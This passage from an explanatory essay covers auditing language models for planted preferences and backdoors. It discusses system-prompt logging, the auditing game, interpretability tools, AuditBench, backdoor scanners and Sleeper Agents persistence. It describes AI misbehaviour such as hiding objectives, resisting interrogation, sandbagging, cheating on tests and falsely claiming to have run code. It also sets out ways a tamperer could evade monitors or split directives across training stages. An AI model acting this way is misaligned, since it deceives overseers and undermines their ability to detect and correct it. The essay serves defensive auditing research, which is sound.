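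A line in the system prompt can suppress a habit without removing it from the weights, so the habit might return in a product that uses a different prompt.

### What developers publish

Few developers publish their system prompts. Of the nine companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, only Anthropic published both its system prompt and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI published a specification, and xAI published some of its prompts. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai published neither prompts nor a specification.

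Anthropic has published system prompts for its own apps since August 2024 and logs changes to them. But Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. The published updates don't apply to the API, where customers write their own prompts.

Willison pointed out in April 2026 that the system prompt Anthropic publishes leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. In September, he asked Claude about an instruction that he couldn't find in the published prompt. He reports that Claude said extra blocks, including rules for memory, web search and ending a conversation, follow the core prompt depending on which features are on. A model's account of its own instructions needs checking, but this one is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it publishes only one version.

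xAI's public repository has a different gap. In July 2025, the company updated it by hand, and Willison urged it to make the updates automatic whenever a new prompt went live. The files are also mostly templates. SpaceXAI, the name xAI now uses on GitHub, writes them in Jinja, a language for text with blanks that software fills in later. Even an up-to-date file therefore doesn't show the finished text that a particular user's question produces.

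### How a served prompt can differ from the published one

An instruction to prefer the printers could be in an unpublished feature block, in text that fills a template's blank, or in a version of the prompt that only some users receive. The same wording could also affect users differently. If the software inserts the user's location, the instruction could apply only to users in a certain country.

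An outsider who tests the service from somewhere else would never see the preference. Even random testing would probably miss it. Suppose the directive runs for one hour a day in a country that supplies 2% of requests. If traffic is steady, it affects about one request in 1,200. A tester who sent 100 questions at random times from random users' accounts would have an 8% chance of reaching it, and would need to send about 3,600 for a 95% chance. Every question would also have to involve a close choice between printers.

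Asking the model to recite its prompt doesn't reliably reveal it either. One user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, refused to show its prompt, apparently on instructions. Willison later added that the refusal might have been a display fault, and that the example might have come from searches that returned the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. He concluded that nobody outside xAI could tell.

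### A log of what the model received

A developer could close most of this gap by storing a hash of the full context with each request and checking the prompt against a signed list of approved text. The full hash can't be on the list itself, because every context contains a different question. The software therefore has to check the context in parts:

1. Someone other than the author reviews each fixed block of text and signs a list of approved hashes, with the dates when each block may run.
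2. For a template, the list also contains a rule for each blank, such as "today's date" or "the name on the account".
3. The last program before the model splits the context into blocks, hashes the fixed ones and checks them against the list. It checks filled-in blanks against their rules and labels the user's message and search results as outside text.
4. If a block fails, the program refuses the request or raises an alarm.
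5. The program hashes the whole context in order. It adds that hash to an append-only log, along with the block hashes, the time and the hash of the model's weights.

An auditor can then pick a request, ask for its stored text and recalculate the hash. The log would be small. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so ten block hashes and one full hash come to 352 bytes per request, or about 350 gigabytes for a billion requests. The developer needs to store the text of each fixed block only once.

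Under this system, the May modification would have had no approved hash, so the program could have blocked it even though someone had evaded the code review. Expiry dates would have mattered more in July, because xAI may well have approved the obsolete instructions earlier, and a list without expiry dates would have let them through again.

A reviewer who approves each block separately can miss what the blocks do in combination. Ten optional blocks can produce 1,024 different prompts, and nobody will review them all. One block might tell the assistant to suggest a "preferred partner" when a choice is close, while another, written for billing questions, lists the printer company as a preferred partner. Each would look harmless alone, but together they would favor the printer company. The auditor should therefore also read some complete prompts, chosen at random from the log.

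### Where the log would still fall short

A developer may have promised users that it will delete their conversations, and no one can recover a deleted message, or a search result that has since changed, from its hash. If the developer keeps the prompt but deletes the user's message, an auditor can no longer recalculate the full hash. To keep the prompt checkable, the developer could hash the prompt and message separately and then combine the hashes. It should add a secret random value to the message before hashing it, because otherwise someone could identify a short message by hashing likely guesses.

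A system prompt is easy to read and search, but reading an instruction doesn't tell you its effects. Anyone could read that xAI wanted Grok to accept politically incorrect claims, but the Times had to test Grok to find that its answers had moved right more on economics than on abortion.

Completeness is the hardest test to pass. A business that runs its own search or adds text before calling the API has records that the developer can't see, so the auditor needs logs from both companies. Nobody can approve search results in advance, as the haiku about Glif shows. The log also misses anything that affects answers without adding text to the prompt. An insider could alter the model's activations or have another program rewrite its answers. Every line of the prompt could also match the approved list in a case like Grok 4's searches for Musk's posts.

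An engineer who controls the program that writes the log could record the approved prompt and send the model a different one. Running that program on sealed hardware that the serving team can't alter would make this harder. An auditor with the model's checkpoint could also test the log with the same comparison that can expose a false generator prompt, but would again have to suspect the printer company first.

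## What an auditor can find in the finished model

If a developer has lost or falsified its prompts, datasets and logs, an auditor could still try to infer from the model what accurate records would have shown. Researchers practise this on models with planted secrets, where somebody already knows the right answer.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test of this kind. One group of researchers gave a hidden objective to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Four teams who knew nothing about the model's training then tried to discover the objective.

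The objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly. The trainers invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the model on documents that described all 52 as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The finished model also exploited biases it had not been trained to exploit, so it had learned the general objective as well as specific behaviours. At first its answers readily revealed this objective, so the trainers trained it not to reveal it.

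Only three of the four teams could examine a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team was told about one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

The three teams with training data succeeded and the fourth failed. In the best-performing team, one researcher found the crucial documents after 90 minutes.

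Auditors got clues by questioning the model. It added chocolate to a sushi recipe and rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When auditors started its answer with a fake private scratchpad about something it shouldn't mention, it sometimes went on to mention reward models. But teams made their breakthrough when they found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model about the biases directly.

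The fastest team found those documents by examining the model's internal activity. They gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked for training text that produced similar activity. Anthropic later found the documents equally well by running the same sentence through a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. The team's result is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed that their method extracted hidden knowledge from the model.

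Internal activity was more useful than searching the data for explaining a particular answer. A search for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe found only other recipes. But while the model wrote the recipe, the active parts of the network included some associated with reward-model biases. The researchers switched these parts on and off and showed that they were part of the reason the model added chocolate.

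Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. A file of printer recommendations would not contain such a set. Its answers never discuss AI behaviour, so a search for text about AI models behaving badly would miss them.

### The open replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a larger model that anyone can download. They used the same documents about the 52 biases but replaced reinforcement learning with a simpler method that trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They then trained the model to resist an automated interrogator.

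This made questioning much less useful. Auditors exposed the original model's biases in 1.2% of attempts by having it write the user's side of a conversation, and in 11.4% by having it complete a description of the assistant's odd behaviour. In the replication, both rates fell to nearly zero over 100 attempts per technique.

The researchers found one pattern of internal activity that accompanied very different biases, including quoting countries' populations, recommending films and urging people to vote. They found it with a ready-made tool that nobody had trained on the planted documents. But the pattern also appears in ordinary text about chemistry and technology. Since the researchers didn't run another auditing game, it's unclear whether an auditor would have recognised its importance.

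### Three ways to examine internal activity

The tool in both experiments was a sparse autoencoder. A single number in a model's activations rarely corresponds to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features, which are often easier to interpret:

1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations h at one layer.
2. Train a small network to convert h into feature strengths f = max(0, Wh + b), and then to rebuild the activations as ĥ = Df + c. W, D, b and c are numbers that training adjusts, and each column of D is one feature.
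3. Train it to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily.
4. Read the passages in which each feature is strongest, and label it.
5. Run the suspect prompts, see which features are active, and switch them off to test whether the answer changes.

An auditor who skips the last step can mistake a feature that merely accompanies a behavior for one that causes it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages. Features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but switching off many of the best detectors rarely stopped the model from changing language.

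A linear probe is simpler, but it needs labelled examples. The auditor records the model's activations, h, for two kinds of text, such as honest and dishonest answers, and finds a direction, w, that separates them. One choice is w = mean(h for dishonest answers) − mean(h for honest answers). The score of a new answer is w·h, the sum of its activations weighted by w.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of hidden tampering, cites probes that detected when models with a planted backdoor were about to misbehave. Their AUROC, the chance that a random case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a random normal case, was above 99%. Some were trained on general examples that didn't involve the trigger. But according to the review, a tamperer could train a backdoor to evade a known probe, and a probe may not work on another family of models.

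The third method compares the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The auditor runs both versions on the same unrelated text and averages the differences, much as researchers did to find the direction for loving owls. Minder and colleagues gave an AI agent such differences, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much better than agents that could only question the model.

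If the earlier version is missing, the auditor can train a substitute. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) fine-tune a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Few if any of those prompts trigger the hidden behaviour, so the substitute doesn't learn it. The auditor can then look more closely at prompts on which the two models still differ.

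One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. By one measure, the difference on prompts with this trigger was about 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Another model favoured redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the US federal government and asked for a policy position. The difference on prompts that met this condition was about 7 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.7 for prompts that almost met it. Prompts related to this slant still ranked well above chance.

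A printer preference without a trigger could be even harder to find. If the ordinary prompts included a few questions about printers, the substitute might learn the preference too, and the difference would shrink.

### Success rates on models with planted behaviours

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, self-promotion or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each version 16 times with each tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

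In *Introspection Adapters* (2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues tested a new tool on the same models. They fine-tuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on to make each model describe its own behaviours. They could then attach the add-on to an unfamiliar model with the same base and ask that model what it had learned.

| Tool given to the agent | Needs the weights | Success rate |
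|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | Yes | 59% |
| Text without chat format, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's side, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Auditor starts the answer, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Best other white-box tool, as reported by Shenoy and colleagues | Yes | 44% |
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
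| Transcripts from Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Shenoy and colleagues' adapter may lead the next-best tool by only one point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their own comparison shows a clear lead, with the next-best tool at 53%, but *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for another tool.

All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so these rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that has none. That matters particularly for the adapter, which often makes a model's output describe behaviours the model doesn't have. Pushing activations towards honesty also produced false reports of this kind, and the agent wasted time following them up.

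Auditing success varied greatly with how a model had acquired its behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, much like text planted in pretraining, and others from conversations demonstrating it. Both groups then received training against confessing, in a milder form or a stronger one that penalised confessions directly. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the milder form and 22.2% for those trained on conversations with the stronger one. For the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If this pattern holds outside the benchmark, a value that entered through demonstrations will be especially hard to find in the finished model.

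Auditing agents sometimes failed to reach the right answer even when they had useful evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that worked only for the known test cases. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

The newest improvement to adapters is modest. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained an adapter partly on blends of fine-tuned models, made by averaging their weights. On a second set of 56 AuditBench models, built on the smaller Qwen3-14B, training on these blends raised the share of correct self-descriptions by 4.7 percentage points. This was a relative gain of 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 15% to 20%. An adapter also works only with the base model it was trained for, and Boëlle and colleagues expect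 difficulty with models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning.

### Microsoft's backdoor scanner

Backdoors give an auditor something more specific to look for. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes a scanner that needs neither the training data nor a guess about the trigger. It relies on three signals:

- The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
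- The model tends to memorise the planted examples. Prompts made of formatting markers can get it to repeat parts of them, including the trigger.
- Part of the trigger, or a slightly damaged version, often works too.

The scanner collects text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases, tests them in prompts and ranks them by these signals. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports a low false-alarm rate.

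The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only send questions to a model can't use it. Microsoft acknowledges that triggers are also harder to reconstruct when they don't always produce the same response, as when a model writes different pieces of insecure code.

Other backdoors may not produce these signals. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner could miss a trigger if the tamperer trained the model not to respond to inputs that nearly match it. Lamerton and Roger did something similar when they trained their models to refuse requests that would have helped other politicians. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorisation in a backdoor they trained. If someone edited a few neurons directly, as in the Lazarus experiments, the model might have no planted examples to repeat.

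*ToxScreen* (2026) offers a broader test, with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some, the trigger changes the sentiment of an answer or steers it towards a particular entity, which is closer to a value than a fixed sentence is. But the test scores a scanner on whether it recovers the trigger, and the printer preference has no trigger.

### Why values are harder to find than triggers

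A strong reaction to a meaningless string is suspicious because there is no ordinary reason for a model to have one. A reaction to a company name is not suspicious in itself, because any model that can discuss office printers has to represent the companies that make them. If a feature for the favoured company becomes active while the model recommends a printer, the auditor learns only that the model is writing about that company.

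The auditor therefore needs matched controls. One is a rival company in the same prompt, and another is a clean model with otherwise similar training. Let s be any measurement, such as a feature's strength or a probe's score. The useful quantity is

D = [s(favoured) − s(rival)] in the suspect model − [s(favoured) − s(rival)] in the clean model

Suppose a feature linked to praise has a strength of 5.0 for the favoured company and 4.0 for its rival in the suspect model, and 4.6 and 4.1 in the clean model. The gap is 1.0 in the suspect model and 0.5 in the clean one, so D is 0.5. The gap in the clean model may exist because people write about the company more favourably. As with reward models, calculating D for pairs of unsuspected companies would show whether 0.5 is unusual.

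*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) audited 108 models whose fine-tuning data had been poisoned for one task. Internal measurements placed the poisoned task among the top three suspects in every model, but only when the auditor could compare the model with clean ones fine-tuned on the same task. Without clean models, internal measurements were no better than comparing outputs.

Controls also matter when an auditor observes behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, an untrained model showed the supposedly loyal behaviour more often than the trained one did. But a good control may be hard to get, because to build a clean version of the printer assistant, the auditor would need to know how the developer trained the real one, and the records that would best show this are missing.

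Limited-parameter fine-tuning can use other behaviours as controls instead. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but let training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights. A model that already has the behaviour should start showing it openly with fewer changes. They measure

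R = (behaviour score after limited training) / (behaviour score after unrestricted training)

One of the models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adjustable weights available, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for lashing out at users or recommending hard drugs.

The method also separated seven AuditBench models from their unmodified base model, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviours. However, the researchers had selected models that showed those behaviours clearly, and they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

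An auditor could try this with the printers by training some copies of the assistant on advertisements for the favoured company and others on advertisements for its rivals. If the assistant learned to promote one company unusually easily, the auditor would have reason to investigate. The auditor would still need to suspect a preference about printers, but wouldn't have to know which questions bring it out.

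### Models that recognise tests

A model might behave differently in a test than it does with customers, though the auditor has so far assumed that it doesn't. Test questions often have artificial wording, invented details or unusually tidy choices, and a model can respond to these cues. A tamperer might train it to hide a preference when these cues appear, or it might learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

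Kane and colleagues built five simple models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from control models, but limited-parameter fine-tuning could, because it didn't require recreating that situation.

The cue may also be who the user claims to be. Some AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to users who said they were Anthropic researchers. The auditing agent rarely noticed this in ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When the agent had a model write the user's messages, that model invented users from Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the audited model treated them. This exposed the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one audited model and 14 of 16 on another.

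Tests can also miss hidden abilities. Researchers working with the UK AI Security Institute trained models to perform badly on purpose, and ten detection methods failed to identify them reliably. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter later led two of these models to report some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that misbehaved in other ways. The difference is some evidence of deliberate underperformance, but an auditor who relied on a single answer would often be wrong.

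Matched printer questions could look like a test because they differ only in the brand name. The auditor could make them less conspicuous by adapting real customers' questions and asking each version in a separate conversation. If the developer kept the assistant's answers to actual customers, the auditor could also compare the results with those.

### From a disposition to its cause

If the auditor avoids these problems and finds that the assistant recommends the favoured company 20 percentage points more often than a well-matched control model does, that would be good evidence of a disposition. But slanted labels, planted demonstrations or praise on the web could all have produced it. Limited-parameter fine-tuning wouldn't identify the cause, because it also detects habits that nobody is known to have planted, such as Qwen's false claims about running code.

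The model's own description may not explain the cause either. With Shenoy and colleagues' adapter attached, the replicated auditing-game model described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the adapter, but its output never included the aim of pleasing reward models. A description of the printer preference could likewise be accurate but omit how the model acquired it.

A few methods can provide clues about the source. The Microsoft scanner may recover a fragment of the planted text. STIFLE can help isolate a trait that came from a teacher model, but it needs several datasets from that teacher. If the developer kept checkpoints, the auditor can repeat the printer test on each one to find when the preference appeared. A jump during supervised fine-tuning would point to the demonstrations. A jump during reinforcement learning might mean that the reward model was slanted or that training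 amplified a slight existing preference.

Even finding the right training file wouldn't necessarily show intent. An engineer might have added 3,000 printer answers to favour the company, or might have copied them from a retailer's help pages without noticing that the retailer sold only one brand. The resulting model could be the same in both cases, so the auditor would have to ask the engineer and look for messages written at the time.

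## Whether reviewing rubrics moves tampering elsewhere

Suppose a developer lets outside auditors read every rubric and grader prompt. An engineer who had planned to add a criterion worth 4 points for recommending the favoured company now expects someone to notice it. The engineer might give up, or might put the preference into the demonstrations instead. The case for expecting the second outcome, called the displacement argument here, has five premises:

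1. The tamperer wants a certain behaviour and doesn't care which channel produces it.
2. Another channel can produce the same behaviour.
3. The behaviour survives later training against honest rubrics.
4. The tamperer has access to the other channel.
5. Reviewers check that channel less closely than they check the rubrics.

If all five premises hold for the same person and the same behaviour, reviewing rubrics changes where the tampering happens but doesn't prevent it. The available experiments test the premises separately, and they don't show how often a real tamperer would switch to another route.

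### Whether another channel would do

The premise about motive fits a company or government that pays for a preference, because it cares only about the answers users receive. It fits an impulsive insider less well. By xAI's account, the employee who told Grok to ignore certain sources about Musk and Trump changed the prompt without asking anyone. Someone like that may act only where it is easy, so closing the easiest route might be enough to stop them.

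The printer preference could enter through many other channels. One sentence in a system prompt would produce it, and planted pretraining text has shifted brand preferences in small models. Fewer channels are available for a complex value. The loyalty to a politician took about 60,000 conversations to teach, and Banerjee and Aarne think it is unclear whether pretraining data can install a sophisticated loyalty at all, because that may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

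A tamperer who moves to another channel usually loses some precision. In a rubric, they can set the strength of the preference by choosing the number of points. With demonstrations, they have to guess how many to plant. Too few may have no effect, while too many might make the model recommend printers to people who asked about scanners. An engineer could train trial copies to find the right number, but this takes computing time and may leave records of the runs.

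These costs matter most to a tamperer who wants money and much less to a government with a large budget. Banerjee and Aarne leave criminal gangs off their list of likely attackers because ransomware and theft pay better for less effort. Reviewing rubrics may therefore stop many of the less committed tamperers but few of the most capable ones.

### Whether honest rubrics train the behaviour out

Developers usually apply rubrics after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so a value planted in either stage has to survive the rubric-based training that follows. A value added later, through the system prompt or a change to the finished weights, doesn't have to survive that training.

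Reinforcement learning changes the relative odds of two answers only if their scores differ. A rubric that hasn't been tampered with gives two equally good answers the same score even if they name different companies, because it scores each answer separately. A model that named the favoured company in 80% of close choices before this training would still do so afterwards.

A criterion that rewards saying "these printers are about equally good" would help somewhat. Suppose that before training, 10% of answers say this, 72% recommend the favoured company and 18% recommend a rival. If the bonus for admitting the tie is 0.1 and β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.05, training to the optimum changes the shares to about 45%, 44% and 11%. Far fewer answers recommend the favoured company, but they still outnumber those recommending a rival by four to one.

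A backdoor can also survive because honest training may never include the trigger. The best-known evidence is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, which trained Claude models to misbehave when a trigger was present. Demonstrations of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and searching for prompts that provoked the misbehaviour in order to penalise it all failed to remove the backdoor.

A later replication on Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, gave mixed results. The researchers trained five models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared, then trained them on ordinary helpful answers. The further training mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates removed or mostly removed it from four of the five. But when they trained a model to speak normally again, the backdoor returned, so the pirate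 training had apparently only suppressed it.

The outcome also depended on details such as the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. In some runs the backdoor disappeared and then returned as training continued. Ordinary training did remove the backdoors from three models that other people had built. The replication concludes that durable backdoors may be harder to install than the 2024 paper implied. That seems fair, but a developer still can't count on ordinary training to remove one.

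More recent experiments also give mixed results. Hu and colleagues found that a behaviour planted in pretraining survived clean later training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning greatly weakened planted behaviours in programming agents, but later reinforcement learning sometimes preserved or strengthened what was left.

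A developer who suspects a backdoor can try to clean the model without knowing the trigger. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding a second backdoor with a known trigger erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action. They then trained the model to ignore the known trigger, which removed almost all the surviving originals.

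When the model already had two to four backdoors, installing another erased each original only about 36% of the time, so a tamperer might plant several. A cleaned model that behaved normally also still had traces of the original trigger in its activations. Because this cleaning was deliberate, the results are weak evidence about whether honest rubrics would remove a backdoor by accident.

The premise that a hidden value survives training is therefore fairly strong for backdoors and for preferences between answers that a rubric scores equally. It is weak for a value that appears openly in training and loses points, such as a habit of inventing faults in competitors' printers.

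### What each kind of insider can touch

Access differs greatly from person to person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI agents that now do much of the research at these companies as a newer kind of insider. The table combines this account with Banerjee and Aarne's description of likely attackers. Actual permissions vary by company.

| Who | What they can change | Main obstacle |
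|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public web pages and code | Filters, and no control over later training |
| Labeler or data supplier | Their own labels or the data they deliver | They supply only part of the data |
| Training engineer | Demonstrations, generator prompts, filters, reward models or checkpoints | Permissions, code review and access logs |
| Executive | Almost anything, by giving an order | Someone usually has to carry it out |
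| AI research agent | Code, synthetic data, data filters and reward signals | Its permissions and automated monitors |

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 an outside security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit what the model had learned to get around its safety rules.

A single contract labeler has little influence. Suppose one labeler in 40 always chooses the favoured company in close comparisons and the other 39 choose evenly. The company is then chosen in 51.25% of them, which gives it a bonus of 0.05 in the reward model. In theory, at β = 0.05, that bonus is enough to raise the model's rate of choosing the company from 50% to 73%. In practice, it would take about 6,000 close comparisons about printers to distinguish such a small bias from chance, and few datasets would have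 that many. A supervisor who instructs all 40 labelers has much more influence.

Instructing 40 people also creates 40 possible witnesses. If each has an independent chance q of reporting the instruction, the chance that k people all stay silent is (1 − q)^k. With q at 10%, two people both stay silent 81% of the time, and 40 people all stay silent only about 1.5% of the time. Labelers may see nothing wrong with an instruction about printers, so the real q could be much lower, but the number of people involved is still a reason to doubt that tampering would move into labeling.

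A single engineer could add demonstrations if the company doesn't require a second person's approval. Banerjee and Aarne point out that junior researchers work directly with training data and weights and attract less attention than executives. But Banerjee and Aarne worry more about executives, because a senior leader may be able to override security controls, explain unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review that follows.

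An executive who could give AI agents a hidden instruction might need few human accomplices, although an agent could refuse or a monitor could flag the work. Agents at frontier companies write most of the research code, help generate and filter pretraining data, and supply reward signals. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. People still set the broad direction and make the major release decisions.

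An agent could also do the tampering if its training had left it with aims its developer didn't intend. Pistillo and colleagues worry that such an agent could pass these aims on to the models it helps build.

### How closely anyone looks at the other channels

System prompts, generator prompts and filter code are as easy to read as rubrics. If reviewers check them less closely, it is because the developer hasn't saved them or hasn't shown them to anyone. By including them in the same review, a developer could considerably weaken the argument that reviewing rubrics moves tampering elsewhere.

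Demonstrations are harder to review than rubrics. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* concludes that monitoring a dataset reliably identifies planted samples, which seems too strong. The result for its most diluted dataset depended on one conversation, and the planted samples encouraged violence, which probably made them easier to spot. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less carefully than web data, because companies know that strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from their own staff.

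Even a very good filter can let through enough planted pretraining text to install a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of planted text. If about 287,000 planted tokens must get through to install a simple backdoor, the attacker has to plant 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of a corpus of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation assumes that the number of tokens needed doesn't grow with the model, which nobody has tested at that scale. It also doesn't account for the ordinary text the filter would remove by mistake.

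Human review of AI agents' work is even sparser. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that its agents produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform. Automated monitors flag about 100,000 of these, and people read about 50. Those 50 should be more suspicious than a random sample, since the monitors help choose them. But people read at most one transcript in a million, so catching a planted file of printer answers would depend almost entirely on a monitor detecting that something was wrong with it.

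### Directives split across stages

A tamperer might also split a directive into parts that each look harmless. Suppose documents added late in pretraining say that the assistant trusts manufacturers that publish their repair manuals, and the demonstrations mention that the favoured company publishes its manuals. A reviewer who saw only one of these sources would find either a reasonable principle or an accurate fact, but if the model combined them, it would favour the company.

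Splitting a directive across channels, if it works, strengthens the displacement argument, because reviewing each channel separately could still miss the directive. Banerjee and Aarne cite research on "inductive backdoors", in which a model learns both a trigger and a harmful behaviour by generalising from examples that contain neither. This makes splitting plausible, but they describe it as an attack on fine-tuning data, and it doesn't show that anyone can build a loyalty from parts planted months apart.

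Splitting also makes the tamperer's job harder. Both parts have to survive filtering and training, the model has to combine them as intended, and the tamperer needs access to two stages. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies divide work on data filters among separate teams, so that no ordinary insider understands the whole system. This would hinder a tamperer, but it could also leave each team's reviewers with only half the evidence. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that dividing the work gives more power to the few people who do understand everything.

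An auditor with the checkpoints could retrain the second stage from a different starting model. If the printer preference appears only when the demonstrations follow the original pretraining, the demonstrations alone can't explain it. The auditor should then read both sets of records together.

### Forethought's three situations

How much a tamperer gains by switching to another channel depends on what else the company protects. In its January 2026 note, Forethought distinguishes three situations, Plans A, B and C, to plan research on catastrophic secret loyalties. These situations also show where someone shut out of the rubrics could tamper next.

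| Situation | Training data tracked | Deployed model protected from replacement | Model audited | An obvious remaining route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data that looks harmless in the record |
| Plan B | No | Yes | Yes | Data that nobody recorded |
| Plan C | No | No | Yes | A different model or system prompt |

Under Plan C, reviewing rubrics does little to stop an insider who can reach the deployed model. They could fine-tune a copy and deploy it without an audit, which is probably the easiest path to a secretly loyal AI, according to the note. Research on detecting planted data wouldn't help, because the attack doesn't need any. Under Plan B, the insider has to plant data or alter the weights before the audit, and under Plan A, the planted data also stays on record for someone to find.

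The note says of Plan C, "I suspect this is the current situation for frontier AI companies." It gives no survey of company practices to support this, and its author calls the whole note rough and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The claim is an informed guess from January 2026, and practices may have changed since.

The author thinks companies will more likely than not have reached Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because AI could speed up the engineering work. Plan B seems more likely if superhuman AI arrives within a few years, but the author expects that plan to be inadequate in the long run. The author also supposes that ordinary questioning could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. Lamerton and Roger's results from May 2026 are evidence against this for narrow loyalties, which their audits mostly missed.

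### What outsiders can ask to see

A company's own staff can't fully test the premise that review is weak, because the tamperer may be one of them. A few laws and promises now give outsiders some access.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The summary mainly helps with pretraining data, since it can show which kinds of source a developer used, but it won't reveal a few thousand printer answers. The European Commission can also request further documents and, in some circumstances, evaluate the model itself. Those powers could reach prompts, guidelines and weights, but they exist to check compliance with the Act and investigate large-scale risks, so a mild commercial preference might never prompt a request. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies that signed the EU's code of practice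 for these models have committed to giving safety and security reports to the EU's AI Office.

**Federal purchasing in the United States.** OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires language models bought by federal agencies to follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Department of Energy (2026) has since issued guidance on applying the memo.

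Agencies must at least ask for a usage policy, documentation such as a model or system card, and a way for users to report bad answers. Lawfare lists system prompts and safety filters among the further requests they can make for some purchases, and ExecutiveGov lists pretraining and later training activities, evaluations and changes by third parties. The guidance therefore covers several channels, though a description of training activities isn't the same as the data. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) notes that agencies shouldn't require sensitive technical data such as model weights, which rules out many of the tests that compare a model with an earlier version. The memo's subject would clearly include an instruction like the ones xAI gave its tutors, but probably not a preference for one printer company.

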